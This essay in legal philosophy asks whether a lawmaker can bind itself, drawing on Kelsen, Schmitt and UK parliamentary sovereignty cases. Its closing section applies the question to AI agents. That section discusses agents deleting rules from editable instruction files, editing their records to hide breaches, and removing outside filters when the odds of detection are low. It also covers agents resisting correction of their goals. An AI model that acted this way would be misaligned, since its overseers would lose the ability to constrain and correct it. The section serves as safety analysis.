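Dyzenhaus explains that the norms form a single order in which each gets its validity from a higher one. The collector's demand depends on a tax statute, and the statute depends on the constitution. The basic norm is at the top, with no norm above it, and lawyers have to assume it. If two norms seem to conflict, a higher norm empowers some official to decide between them.

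Kelsen compared the theory of self-limitation to theology. In Jellinek's doctrine, the state creates the law and then submits to it, much as the Christian God creates the world and its laws and then becomes a man subject to them. Kelsen thought that in both cases people had invented a being behind a system of laws and then had to explain how the being and the system were connected. In his view, the puzzle of how the state binds itself disappears once people stop imagining a state behind the law.

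The repeal argument also changes. When a parliament abolishes a tax, its members use a power that one norm gives them to change another, rather than escaping an obligation. Their power goes only as far as the norm that confers it, so a parliament that votes without the required quorum changes nothing. The repeal argument gets much of its appeal from picturing a single person who binds himself and then releases himself.

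Kelsen's solution, however, makes every state a state under law, even a tyranny, because it identifies the state with the legal order. He therefore considered the term *Rechtsstaat* (a state governed by law) redundant, though it had been the slogan of liberal reformers for decades. Jhering's distinction between a despot and a government that respects its own rules becomes only a difference in the content of the rules. A despot's law authorises nearly everything he does, far more than a liberal constitution would.

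A further difficulty is that the state seems unable to break its own law. If a collector takes a merchant's coins and no norm authorises him to do so, the taking is not an act of the state, and the collector is just a thief. The merchant can sue him, but he may have spent the money. The merchant has a claim against the state only if the legal order includes a rule that makes the treasury pay. Article 131 of the 1919 Weimar Constitution was such a rule. It normally made the German state liable when an official exercising public power breached a duty he owed to somebody.

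The question of whether the state obeys the law also returns as the question of whether officials do. Kelsen took this into account, since he held that a legal order is valid only if people by and large comply with it. He also helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, which set up a court that could annul statutes, and he served on that court. Its rulings on the remarriage of divorced Catholics angered the conservative government, and a constitutional amendment in 1929 ended the terms of all the judges. Kelsen lost his seat and left for Cologne. The amendment was legally valid, so his theory gave no grounds for objecting to it, even though it removed the people who were holding the government to the constitution.

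### Schmitt and the exception

Jhering's own theory allowed the state to break its law in an emergency. He imagined a commander who could save a besieged fortress only by demolishing private houses, although the constitution made property inviolable. Jhering said the commander must demolish them, because law exists for the sake of society. He wanted legislation to provide for such cases in advance, through martial law for example, and he thought the government should compensate the owners. But he wrote that whether an emergency really existed was a political question about the particular case, and he did not pursue it.

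Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, made that question central in 1922. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote. He argued that norms apply to normal situations and that no norm can describe every emergency beforehand, so somebody has to decide that the situation is no longer normal and what to do about it. That person can suspend the norms and therefore stands outside them. Dyzenhaus says that Jellinek's theory had described the state as both a legal person and a social fact about power, and that Kelsen developed the legal half while Schmitt developed the half about power.

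Schmitt's premise that the drafters of a constitution cannot list every emergency in advance is hard to deny. But they can say who decides whether there is an emergency, how long that person's powers last and who can end them. A person who decides under such rules is no more outside the law than a doctor whom the law allows to declare a patient dead. Hermann Heller, a socialist jurist and an opponent of Schmitt, took roughly this view. According to Dyzenhaus, Heller agreed that somebody must make the final decision, but insisted that law constitutes whoever makes that decision.

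The Weimar constitution had rules of this kind. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures and suspend certain basic rights, but he had to inform the Reichstag (the parliament) and cancel the measures if it demanded. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of the government's budget, President Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day. About a week later, he issued a new version of the decree, while there was no Reichstag to cancel it.

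Hindenburg escaped a limit on one constitutional power by using another, the power to dissolve the Reichstag. Schmitt's supporters can say that this revealed who was really sovereign, but it shows that the drafters had left a gap between two articles, which a different article might have closed.

An attempted coup ten years earlier is harder for Schmitt to explain. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied the government district of Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor. Kapp decided that the situation was exceptional. The central bank refused to give him money without a proper signature, many civil servants ignored his orders, and the unions called a general strike. He gave up within five days. Schmitt could answer that Kapp never became sovereign because his decision did not take effect. But a decision on the exception then depends on officials to carry it out,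 and in 1920 many of them first asked whether the man giving the orders was entitled to give them.

### The ship at the Kiel Canal

Jellinek had begun with treaties, which are an easier case than statutes because they involve another party. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) note that theorists have worried for centuries about how international law can bind states that are supposed to have no higher authority. The Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague faced this question in its first contested case.

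In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamer on charter to a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with munitions for Poland. Germany refused to let it through. It said it was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and its neutrality regulations prohibited such cargoes. But in the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had agreed to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations with which it was at peace. Germany argued that the treaty could not have taken away its right to remain neutral, which it considered an essential part of its sovereignty.

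In August 1923 the court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three. It accepted that a treaty of this kind restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights. But it did not consider making such a treaty a surrender of sovereignty, because the power to enter into international commitments is itself part of sovereignty. Germany also could not rely on its own neutrality regulations, because a state cannot cancel a treaty obligation by domestic order.

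Duguit's objection does not apply here, because Germany could not remove the limit without the other parties' consent. Bodin's prince is bound in the same way when he makes a contract with another prince. But Bodin would have excused a promise obtained by intimidation, and Germany had signed at Versailles under the threat of invasion.

The judgment also fits Jellinek's theory less well than it first seems. If Germany's own will were the only source of the obligation, a later change of will should have ended it. Jellinek tried to avoid this result by arguing that the state's will has a "logically inherent limitation" (quoted by Benvenisti), set by the state's basic purposes, which include dealing with other states that increasingly depend on one another. But a state can have good reason to deal with its neighbours and still want to break one treaty. The obligation depends on a rule that Germany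 did not make, namely that agreements bind the parties.

Kelsen regarded international law as a legal order to which states belong much as corporations belong to a state. A company that signs a lease is bound by the law of contract, which gives it the power to make leases and holds it to them afterwards, rather than by its own will. In 1920 Kelsen recommended that lawyers give up the concept of sovereignty altogether.

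A statute usually has no second party who must consent before the state can change it. The Berlin landowner had no agreement with Prussia about the height of his house, so Prussia could change the rules in 1907 without his consent. Germany did need the Allies' consent to change its agreement with them, and in this case it needed their consent even to obey the court. The judges had awarded about 140,000 French francs in damages, but Germany did not pay because the Reparation Commission, through which the Allies controlled its foreign payments, refused permission.

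## Can the UK Parliament bind its successors?

No written constitution limits the UK Parliament, so the argument that a lawmaker cannot bind itself has had more practical effect in Britain than almost anywhere else. British lawyers usually ask whether one Parliament can pass an Act that a later Parliament cannot repeal, or can repeal only by a special procedure, such as a referendum or a two-thirds majority. They call such a procedural requirement a manner and form rule, because it governs how Parliament makes laws rather than what the laws may say.

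### Dicey's Parliament

A. V. Dicey, a professor at Oxford, gave the traditional doctrine its standard form. In *The Nature of Parliamentary Sovereignty* (1885), he argued that the sovereignty of Parliament is "a legal fact" and that none of the alleged legal limits on it existed. By Parliament he meant the monarch, the Lords and the Commons acting together. He held that Parliament can make or unmake any law, and that English law allows nobody to set its Acts aside.

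Dicey drew a good deal on Austin, but his main claim was about what English law recognises, so he needed historical evidence for it. The union of 1707 required professors in Scottish universities to accept the Presbyterian confession of faith, but Parliament dropped the requirement for most professors in 1853. The 1800 union with Ireland joined the English and Irish churches "for ever", but Parliament separated them in 1869.

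Dicey also gave an example much like our ruler's decree about taxes. In 1778, hoping to end the American war, Parliament declared that it would no longer tax the colonies to raise revenue. Dicey thought Parliament could legally repeal this declaration, however foolish that would be.

In these examples, Parliament broke its promises without consequence, but it is unclear from them how a court would have responded to someone who relied on one of those promises.

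### The price of slum land

Two companies that owned slum property brought this question to the courts in the 1930s. An Act of 1919 set the compensation public authorities had to pay for land they took, and provided that inconsistent provisions in the Acts authorising a purchase would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous terms for slums. In *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), the owner asked for the 1919 terms. Mr Justice Avory said that no Act can effectively provide "that no future Act shall interfere with its provisions". He held that if two Acts cannot be reconciled, the later one repeals the earlier one by implication.

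The Court of Appeal agreed two years later in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health*, a case about a clearance scheme in London. Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation". But the 1919 Act did not require a referendum or a special majority before Parliament could change it. So the two cases establish that a clause in an ordinary Act cannot prevent a later Act from impliedly repealing it, and Maugham's remark about form went further than the case required.

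Implied repeal differs from our ruler's bold defence that she repealed her decree simply by breaking it. Parliament repealed the 1919 terms by passing another Act, with all the usual stages in both houses. If Liverpool had in 1924 paid a slum owner less than the 1919 terms required, it would have broken the law.

### Wade and Jennings

H. W. R. Wade (1955), in *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty*, tried to explain why judges always prefer the later Act. His argument goes roughly like this:

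1. Courts obey Acts of Parliament, but no Act can be the source of that rule, because judges would have no reason to obey such an Act unless they already accepted the rule.
2. The rule therefore rests on the judges' acceptance of it.
3. A rule that no Act could create is also one that no Act can change.
4. Since the rule tells judges to obey the latest Act, an Act that forbids its own repeal is trying to change the rule, and fails.

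Wade thought the rule could change. English judges had enforced the Acts of the republican parliaments after Charles I's execution, but stopped when Charles II returned in 1660. Wade called a change of this kind a revolution, because the judges transferred their loyalty without any law requiring them to.

The third step is the doubtful one. Parliament did not create the common law of contract either, but it can change it. Wade answered that the rule about obeying Acts is unlike other common law because every Act gets its authority from it, so Parliament would have to use the rule to alter it. But lawmakers regularly use a rule to change that same rule. Suber (1999), in *Self-Reference in Law*, recalls that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought it contradictory to use a constitution's amending clause to amend that clause. Nearly every state with such a clause has done so anyway, and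 neither officials nor citizens seem to have been troubled by it.

Wade was attacking a view that Ivor Jennings had put forward in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933). Jennings started from the fact that judges obey only what Parliament has passed in the manner the law requires. The lawyer Richard Latham observed that if the king, Lords and Commons met in one room and voted unanimously, they would still not have made a statute. Jennings argued that the required manner is itself a matter of law, and that Parliament can change any law, so it can require a referendum before some future bill becomes an Act. On his view, if a later Parliament skips the referendum, it has not passed an Act, and Maugham's principle does not apply.

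This makes a manner and form rule a disability, because a later Parliament that votes without the referendum commits no wrong but changes nothing.

Jennings's theory needs some way to tell a procedure from a prohibition. A requirement that 51 per cent of voters approve a bill leaves Parliament able to pass it. Requiring 99 per cent would in practice forbid the bill, and a Parliament that could impose such a requirement could bind its successors on any subject.

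### Unlimited or illimitable

Hart distinguished two kinds of parliamentary sovereignty in *The Concept of Law*. A Parliament with continuing sovereignty can make any law except one that reduces the powers of later Parliaments. A Parliament with self-embracing sovereignty can make that kind of law too, but it loses this power once it has used it to the full. Hart compared the first to a god who is omnipotent at every moment and so can never limit himself, and the second to a god who can give up his omnipotence.

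Hart saw nothing illogical in either arrangement. Which one a country has depends on what its officials accept, and he thought the English courts had accepted continuing sovereignty, at least in that Parliament cannot make an Act unrepealable. He thought the question of manner and form was less settled.

Suber uses the same choice against Austin, who held that every sovereign is both unlimited and impossible to limit. If Parliament can pass an Act that no later Parliament can repeal, it can be limited; if it cannot, it is already limited, because there is a law it has no power to make. As Suber puts it, "No sovereign can be both unlimited and illimitable". He compares the puzzle to the old one about whether a deity can create a stone too heavy for her to lift.

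Being unable to bind itself restricts a Parliament that wants to give a lasting guarantee, though an Austinian might reply that this is hardly a restriction. The Scots who negotiated the union in 1707 wanted permanent protection for their church, and under continuing sovereignty Parliament could not give it to them, however sincerely it wished to.

Suber thinks that the power to amend a constitution extends to every earlier law, so the people can never place an irrevocable limit on themselves, other than their inability to do so. Hobbes's repeal argument fits that arrangement best, because a lawmaker with continuing sovereignty can always repeal any law. But it can always do so only because it lacks the legal power to make a law permanent. The argument's first premise therefore depends on the sort of limit that Austin said a sovereign could not have.

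The Statute of Westminster (1931) is also a difficult case for continuing sovereignty. In it, Parliament declared that no future Act would become part of a dominion's law unless the Act stated that the dominion had requested it and consented. Lord Sankey, a British judge, said in 1935 that Parliament could in theory repeal this provision, but that the theory had nothing to do with reality. Even if judges in London had obeyed a repeal, judges in Ottawa or Cape Town would probably have ignored it, and on Wade's own account judges determine the rule about whom to obey.

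### Sydney and Cape Town

The best-known decisions on manner and form come from two countries that Britain once governed. In 1929 the conservative government of New South Wales expected Labor to win the next election and abolish the state's appointed upper house, the Legislative Council. So it passed an Act requiring voters to approve any bill to abolish the Council before the bill could go to the governor for assent. The Act also required a referendum to repeal this rule, to stop Labor from repealing it first and then abolishing the Council without a vote.

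Labor won, and in 1930 both houses passed a bill to repeal the rule and another to abolish the Council, without a referendum on either. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the Council sued to stop the bills from reaching the governor. They won in the Australian courts, and again in May 1932 before the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for the empire. A government held the referendum in 1961, and voters chose to keep the Council.

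*Trethowan* shows that a legislature can bind its successors with a rule it made, and that the rule can protect itself from repeal. But the judges relied on a British Act of 1865, which let colonial legislatures alter their constitutions only in the manner and form that the law in force required. New South Wales had a legal superior at Westminster, so Austin could easily have explained the decision.

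Owen Dixon, one of the Australian judges, considered what would happen if Westminster passed an Act requiring a referendum before its own repeal. He thought the requirement would be law until the monarch assented to a repeal, so presenting a repeal bill for assent without a referendum would be unlawful. He left open whether the repeal would be valid if the monarch assented anyway. On this view, even a rule that Parliament can override binds until Parliament overrides it, as Cohen said of a lawmaker's own laws.

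By 1951, South Africa's Parliament no longer had a legal superior. The British Act of 1909 that created the Union of South Africa protected the voting rights of non-white men in the Cape. The South African Parliament could take those rights away because of race only if both houses sat together and two thirds of all their members agreed. In 1951 the National Party government used ordinary majorities in each house to put voters classed as "Coloured", the official term for people of mixed ancestry, on a separate roll. It argued that the Statute of Westminster had freed the South African Parliament from British Acts, including the 1909 Act.

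In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952), five judges unanimously held the new law void. They reasoned that a group of politicians is a parliament only because rules make it one. On this one subject, those rules gave the power to make law to the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority. South Africa was still sovereign despite having such a rule, as was the United States.

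*Harris* is a problem for the no-superior argument, because by 1952 nobody outside South Africa was giving its Parliament orders, yet the rule against changing Cape voting rights by an ordinary majority still bound it. The case is weaker support for Jennings, because the South African Parliament had never had the power to change those rights by an ordinary majority and so had not bound itself. Wade stressed this difference from Westminster.

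The government then had Parliament set up a "High Court of Parliament", made up of its own members, to review the judges' decisions. This court upheld the voting law, but the judges held that the court was void too. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate and filled it with supporters, which gave it two thirds of a joint sitting. It also increased the number of judges who heard such cases from five to eleven. Parliament put the Coloured voters on the separate roll in 1956 by the required procedure, and the enlarged court accepted this with one dissent. The rule had delayed the government for five years, but it failed because a simple majority could decide who sat in the Senate.

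### Foxes and the Parliament Acts

British judges came closest to addressing the question in *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005), which reached the House of Lords. The claimants hunted foxes and wanted to continue. They admitted that the Hunting Act 2004 had followed the procedure in the Parliament Act 1949, but argued that the 1949 Act was itself invalid.

The Parliament Act 1911 allowed the Commons and the monarch to pass most bills without the Lords after a delay of two years. They used that procedure in 1949 to cut the delay to one year. The claimants argued that the 1911 Act had only delegated a power to the Commons and the monarch, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own powers. All nine judges disagreed, holding that an Act passed under the 1911 procedure is a full Act of Parliament. The decision contradicted Wade's view that such Acts are delegated legislation,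 and confirmed that Parliament can make it easier to legislate.

The case did not raise the question of whether Parliament can make laws harder to pass, but some of the judges discussed it. Lady Hale wrote that if Parliament can redefine itself downwards, by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it may well be able to redefine itself upwards, by requiring a special majority or a referendum. Lord Steyn took a similar view. He also suggested that since judges had created the supremacy of Parliament, they might have to qualify it if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review. Lord Hope thought that parliamentary sovereignty was no longer absolute, but he repeated that no Parliament can bind its successors.

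The 1911 procedure does not cover a bill to extend a Parliament's life beyond five years. Some of the judges considered whether the Commons could use the procedure first to delete this exception and then to extend the Parliament's life. Most of those who discussed the point thought it could not, even though the 1911 Act does not expressly protect the exception in the way that New South Wales protected its referendum. Lord Bingham thought it could. These remarks do not bind later courts, because the judges did not need them to decide the case.

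### Acts that resist silent repeal

Other cases have weakened the rule that a later Act always prevails. The European Communities Act 1972, which gave effect to Britain's membership of what became the European Union, made Acts "passed or to be passed" subject to Community law. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 then kept Spanish-owned companies from registering fishing boats as British. By the reasoning in the slum cases, the later Act should have prevailed, but in the *Factortame* litigation of 1990, the House of Lords ordered the government not to enforce the 1988 rules against the companies while their challenge under Community law was pending.

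So the Parliament of 1972 had apparently limited the Parliament of 1988. Wade concluded that the judges had carried out a revolution in his sense. A less dramatic explanation is that they read an unstated exception for Community law into every later Act, and would have dropped it if Parliament had told them to. *Factortame* does not settle which is right, because the 1988 Act did not expressly override Community law. Either way, Parliament could remove the limit, and it did so by repealing the 1972 Act with an ordinary statute when Britain left the EU.

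Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer, had sold bananas by the pound in breach of metric regulations made under the 1972 Act. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), his lawyers argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed pounds, had impliedly repealed the power to make such regulations. Lord Justice Laws found no conflict between the two Acts, which was enough to defeat the argument. But he also said that a later Act repeals a "constitutional statute" only if its words make that intention unmistakable. He counted Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights, the Acts of Union, the Human Rights Act and the 1972 Act among these statutes.

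Laws said that judges had given these Acts their protection through the common law, and that Parliament could not have done so because it cannot dictate the form of later legislation. Under this theory, the Parliament of 1972 did not bind its successors. Judges require clearer words for some repeals than for others, which is a very mild manner and form rule.

The Supreme Court took up the idea in 2014, when opponents of the HS2 railway argued that Parliament's procedure for approving it fell short of a European directive. Lord Neuberger and Lord Mance suggested that constitutional statutes might not all be equal, and that the 1972 Act might never have authorised courts to override a rule as basic as the Bill of Rights' ban on questioning proceedings in Parliament. The court did not have to decide the point, because it read the directive in a way that avoided any conflict.

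In the *Miller* case of January 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that ministers could not begin Britain's withdrawal from the EU without an Act of Parliament. It described the European Communities Act 1972 as constitutional in character, but said that the Act had not changed the fundamental rule about what counts as law and would have effect only for as long as Parliament wished. The ruling therefore restricted ministers but not Parliament, which gave them the authority they needed about seven weeks later.

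The judges in *Miller* also refused to enforce the convention that Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature. The Scotland Act 2016 had stated this convention for Scotland, but the court read the provision as recording a political practice, which Austin would have classed as positive morality rather than law.

*Allister* (2023) tested the idea of constitutional statutes on one of the oldest, the Act of Union of 1800, which promised the people of Great Britain and Ireland equal treatment in trade. In a 2019 debate, the unionist MP Sammy Wilson complained that Boris Johnson's withdrawal agreement would subject goods entering Northern Ireland from Great Britain to customs checks and declarations (Hansard, *Early Parliamentary General Election*, 2019). Jim Allister and other unionists later took that complaint to court, relying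 on the Act.

In *Allister*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the promise had to give way. An Act of 2020 had inserted a provision that gave effect to the agreement and made other legislation subject to it. The provision did not name the Act of Union, but the court thought its words were clear enough, and called the debate about constitutional statutes and implied repeal academic. The court described the promise as modified, so it remains on the statute book and could recover its full effect if the agreement ended. The decision shows that sweeping general words can override even a constitutional statute. It is still uncertain what happens when Parliament's words are less clear, but none of these cases prevents Parliament from repealing a constitutional statute outright.

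### Two thirds of all MPs

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 shows how much a rule can restrain a government even though Parliament can repeal it. Before 2011, a prime minister could ask the monarch for an election at almost any time. The Act fixed elections at five-year intervals. UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election* (2019) explains that the Act allowed an earlier election if two thirds of the whole House agreed, or if the House accepted the motion without a vote. An early election could also follow if MPs passed a motion of no confidence and did not confirm another government within 14 days. With 650 seats, two thirds meant 434 votes. Theresa May won 522 votes for an early election in April 2017.

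In September 2019 Boris Johnson had no majority and wanted an election on 15 October, before Britain was due to leave the EU on 31 October. He tried three times under the 2011 Act and then introduced a bill.

| Date in 2019 | Question | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | First motion | 298 | 56 | 434 |
| 10 September, after midnight | Second motion | 293 | 46 | 434 |
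| 28 October | Third motion | 299 | 70 | 434 |
| 29 October | Bill, third reading | 438 | 20 | More for than against |

The official minutes of the second vote, in the House of Commons' *Votes and Proceedings* (2019), record the motion as "agreed to" but note that fewer than two thirds had supported it. The House approved the motion by 293 to 46, but the vote had no legal effect. The Cotswold Journal (2019) reported that the third motion fell 135 votes short of the number it needed to have any force.

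Because the Act counted seats rather than votes cast, Labour could defeat the motions by staying away. Its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, told the House on 28 October that he did not trust Johnson to keep to an election date. He wanted the date fixed in law and the danger of leaving the EU without a deal removed first. A motion could not fix the date, because the 2011 Act left polling day to the prime minister's recommendation. After losing the vote, Johnson announced a short bill that named 12 December as polling day.

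UK Parliament's *MPs have voted for a early parliamentary general election* (2019) reports that the bill passed its second reading without a vote the next day. MPs rejected Labour's proposal to move the election to 9 December by 315 to 295, and then passed the bill by 438 to 20. UK Parliament's *This week in the Commons* (2019) dates royal assent to 31 October.

The *Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019*, barely a page long, set an election for 12 December and required that day to be treated as if it had been fixed under the 2011 Act. According to its official notes, this brought in the 2011 Act's rules for dissolving Parliament. The two-thirds rule stayed in force for any later motion.

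Nobody involved breached a duty. Johnson could ask for an election as often as he liked, and he faced no legal penalty for failing to get one. The rule took away the prime minister's power to obtain an election just by asking the queen, and a majority of the Commons could not give him one by a motion with fewer than 434 votes.

Johnson got his election 58 days later than he had wanted, which made a large practical difference. A separate Act, which received royal assent on 9 September, had meanwhile obliged him to ask the EU for more time if Parliament had not approved a deal. If he had won a majority on 15 October, he could have tried to repeal that Act before Britain's departure date, which had moved to the end of January by the time of the December election.

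The 2011 Act set a two-thirds threshold for a motion of the Commons but did not change the majority Parliament needed to pass a bill, so the 2019 Act did not test Jennings's theory. A majority of one would have been enough to pass the 2019 bill, but 438 MPs voted for it, four more than that threshold.

Parliament could have passed the same bill in September, as a defender of Hobbes can point out, but Johnson could not have made it do so. Labour could have defeated the bill by voting against it instead of abstaining, and MPs could have amended its terms, which they could not do with the motion. On 4 September the government wanted to be free of the rule, but most MPs were not willing to release it.

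Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022, which restored prime ministers' power to request an election. The same Act repealed the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019 on 24 March 2022, more than two years after the only election held under it.

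## Does a constraint bind an AI that can rewrite it?

Boris Johnson could not escape the two-thirds rule in 2019 until enough MPs agreed to release him. A computer program that keeps its rules in a text file may only have to save a new version of the file, which it can do alone, silently and immediately. That meets three of the four conditions for saying that a rule does not bind someone who can repeal it. The fourth condition is that the repeal works retroactively, which deleting the rule does not achieve. But if the program can also edit its own records, there may be no way to tell that it broke the rule.

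The repeal argument looks stronger for an AI than for a king. How strong it is depends partly on what the AI can edit and who can undo the edit. It also depends on Hobbes's assumption that whoever can drop a rule will sometimes want to.

### What an AI can edit

An AI modifies itself when it changes its own code, goals, trained parameters or standing instructions. The instructions are the easiest to change. OpenClaw, for example, is a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it stores the agent's instructions in ordinary text files and shows them to the model on every turn. AGENTS.md contains the agent's rules of behaviour and priorities, and SOUL.md describes its persona and limits. The agent can edit its own configuration. The software also truncates long files, by default at 20,000 characters, so a rule could stop reaching the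 model just because the file had grown.

The owner can restore a deleted rule, but only if she notices it is gone. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents can edit their SOUL.md files and create new agents, and that they tend to run on personal devices and private cloud accounts, out of public view.

An AI might also rewrite the software around the model, such as its tools and the steps it follows in a task. Whoever runs the system can reverse this too, if they have kept the earlier versions. The trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to input, are usually harder to reach. If an agent uses a model over the internet, the parameters are on the developer's computers and the agent has no access to them.

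Finally, an AI could help train its successor. Developers already use their models to write code for later ones, so a system could weaken the constraints on the next system without changing itself. The developer could retrain the successor, but that would cost far more than restoring a text file.

### Why an agent might keep a rule it could delete

The main reply to the repeal argument is that an agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. He represented those goals as a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number that is higher for better outcomes. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an arsonist suggesting to a book-loving agent that it should want to burn books. The change would be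 a disaster by the agent's present goals, so it has strong reason to refuse.

The ruler wants money, but her own decree forbids taxes without a vote. If she cared more about keeping the decree than about getting the money, she could still repeal it but would not want to.

Omohundro allowed that a system might sometimes change its own goals. If its goals take up a lot of storage, it might delete parts it does not expect to need. He thought this unlikely, but it would be a problem for safety rules, because many of them cover emergencies that the system may not expect to face. A system in a conflict might also give itself a desire for revenge so that others would believe its threats.

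Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the last exception to cooperation, bargaining and promises. The exception applies in these cases only if others can see at least part of the agent's goals. If an AI visibly rewrote its goals so that it wanted to repay its lenders, they would have better assurance than a king's decree, because the AI would then have no wish to change its goals back. It would come close to binding itself, which Hobbes thought impossible.

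### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states Omohundro's argument mathematically. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses the goal or decision rule it will use at the next step. It scores between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies a score's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The most the agent can expect in total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

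Whether the agent changes its goal depends on how it scores the future. Write uₜ for its goal at step t and hₜ for everything that has happened up to then. One kind of agent scores each step by the goal it will have afterwards:

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

Another applies its present goal to every later step:

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The agent's predictions matter too, because an agent that changes itself will act differently later. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

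| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Who it assumes will choose its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or its modified self | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | Is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified self | Makes only harmless changes |

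Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own goal. The hedonistic agent gives itself a goal that awards the maximum score in every situation, so it gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win if it had such a goal. That result is bad by its present goal, so it keeps the goal it has.

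The proof for the realistic agent proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has so far chosen the best available actions by its original goal. Switching to a decision rule that would choose worse ones would score lower than carrying on as before, so the agent does not switch. The same reasoning applies at each later step. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for agents that must expect a definite gain before changing themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that even an agent that breaks ties at random makes only harmless changes.

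The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which is a more complete power of repeal than Hobbes's sovereign has, and the realistic agent still keeps its goal. But this result depends on demanding assumptions. The agent always finds the best action, and it knows which of its actions will change it and how. Its goal assigns no value, positive or negative, to self-modification as such. Nobody else can change the goal, or change it back. The result also doesn't show whether the original goal was a good one, and it doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the score.

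### A penalty of 1,000

Suppose an agent can do a job by following a rule, which earns 10 points, or by breaking it, which earns 15. Its current goal subtracts 1,000 points for breaking the rule. Before it starts the job, it can delete this penalty from its goal.

| Plan | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it will have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the penalty and comply | 10 | 10 |
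| Keep the penalty and breach | −985 | −985 |
| Delete the penalty and comply | 10 | 10 |
| Delete the penalty and breach | −985 | 15 |

If an agent scores the future by the goal it will have then, it deletes the penalty and breaks the rule, because doing so scores 15, the highest number in the last column. This is what we would expect from the repeal argument.

A realistic agent uses the middle column. Deleting the penalty and then complying would score 10, the same as keeping it, but the agent knows that without the penalty it would break the rule for the extra 5. Deleting the penalty would therefore score −985, so the agent keeps the penalty. An ignorant agent wrongly assumes it would go on complying, so it expects 10 either way and might delete the penalty while tidying up its code.

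The rule could instead be placed in an outside filter that blocks any breach, with no penalty in the agent's goal. The agent's only goal is then the highest yield. It gets 10 with the filter and 15 without it, so it gains 5 by removing the filter. The agent is in the same position as the ruler who wants the merchants' silver when her own decree forbids her to take it.

The operators can make removing the filter less attractive by watching for it. If they catch the agent with probability p and shut it down, so that it earns nothing, removing the filter is worth 15 × (1 − p) on average. The agent gains by trying if p is less than one third. A filter therefore needs somebody to enforce it, much as a ban on selling the royal domain needed officials willing to refuse the sale.

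Omohundro expected powerful systems to treat outside barriers as "problems to solve". He was equally doubtful about giving a system an aversion to editing its own code, because it could build another system to do the editing. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make a related objection to penalties in *Corrigibility*. An agent with a penalty for deception still has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that its definition of deception does not cover. In the example, the agent that keeps its penalty of 1,000 would still gain by finding an act that yields 15 and follows the wording of the rule but not its purpose.

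### Small errors and late losses

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines whether the reassuring result holds when an agent is slightly imperfect. If the agent's goal, picture of the world or discounting of the future is slightly wrong, but it always chooses the best action by its own standards, the ability to modify itself does not make the damage grow over time, because it sees no advantage in becoming worse. Real systems, however, do not always find the best action, as this result assumes.

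It is different if the agent's choices may fall short of the best by a small amount ε. By step t, self-modification may then have cost it, on average, up to

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

in future value. The growth comes from discounting. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, a loss of 1 that begins at step 23 counts for slightly less than 0.1 at the start, so an agent with this margin of error may accept a change that causes it. By step 45 the possible loss has reached 10, which is everything the agent could have earned. A more short-sighted agent can deteriorate faster.

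These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way, which is a large assumption for any system in use. But the penalty example now looks less safe. The agent keeps the rule because deleting it would lead to a very bad score, and if that score lies far enough in the future, a small error is enough to make the agent overlook it.

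### An agent that will not be corrected

The realistic agent has a different defect, which no amount of intelligence would remove. It keeps its goals even when they aren't the ones its designers intended. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues list such resistance among the problems with their own realistic agents.

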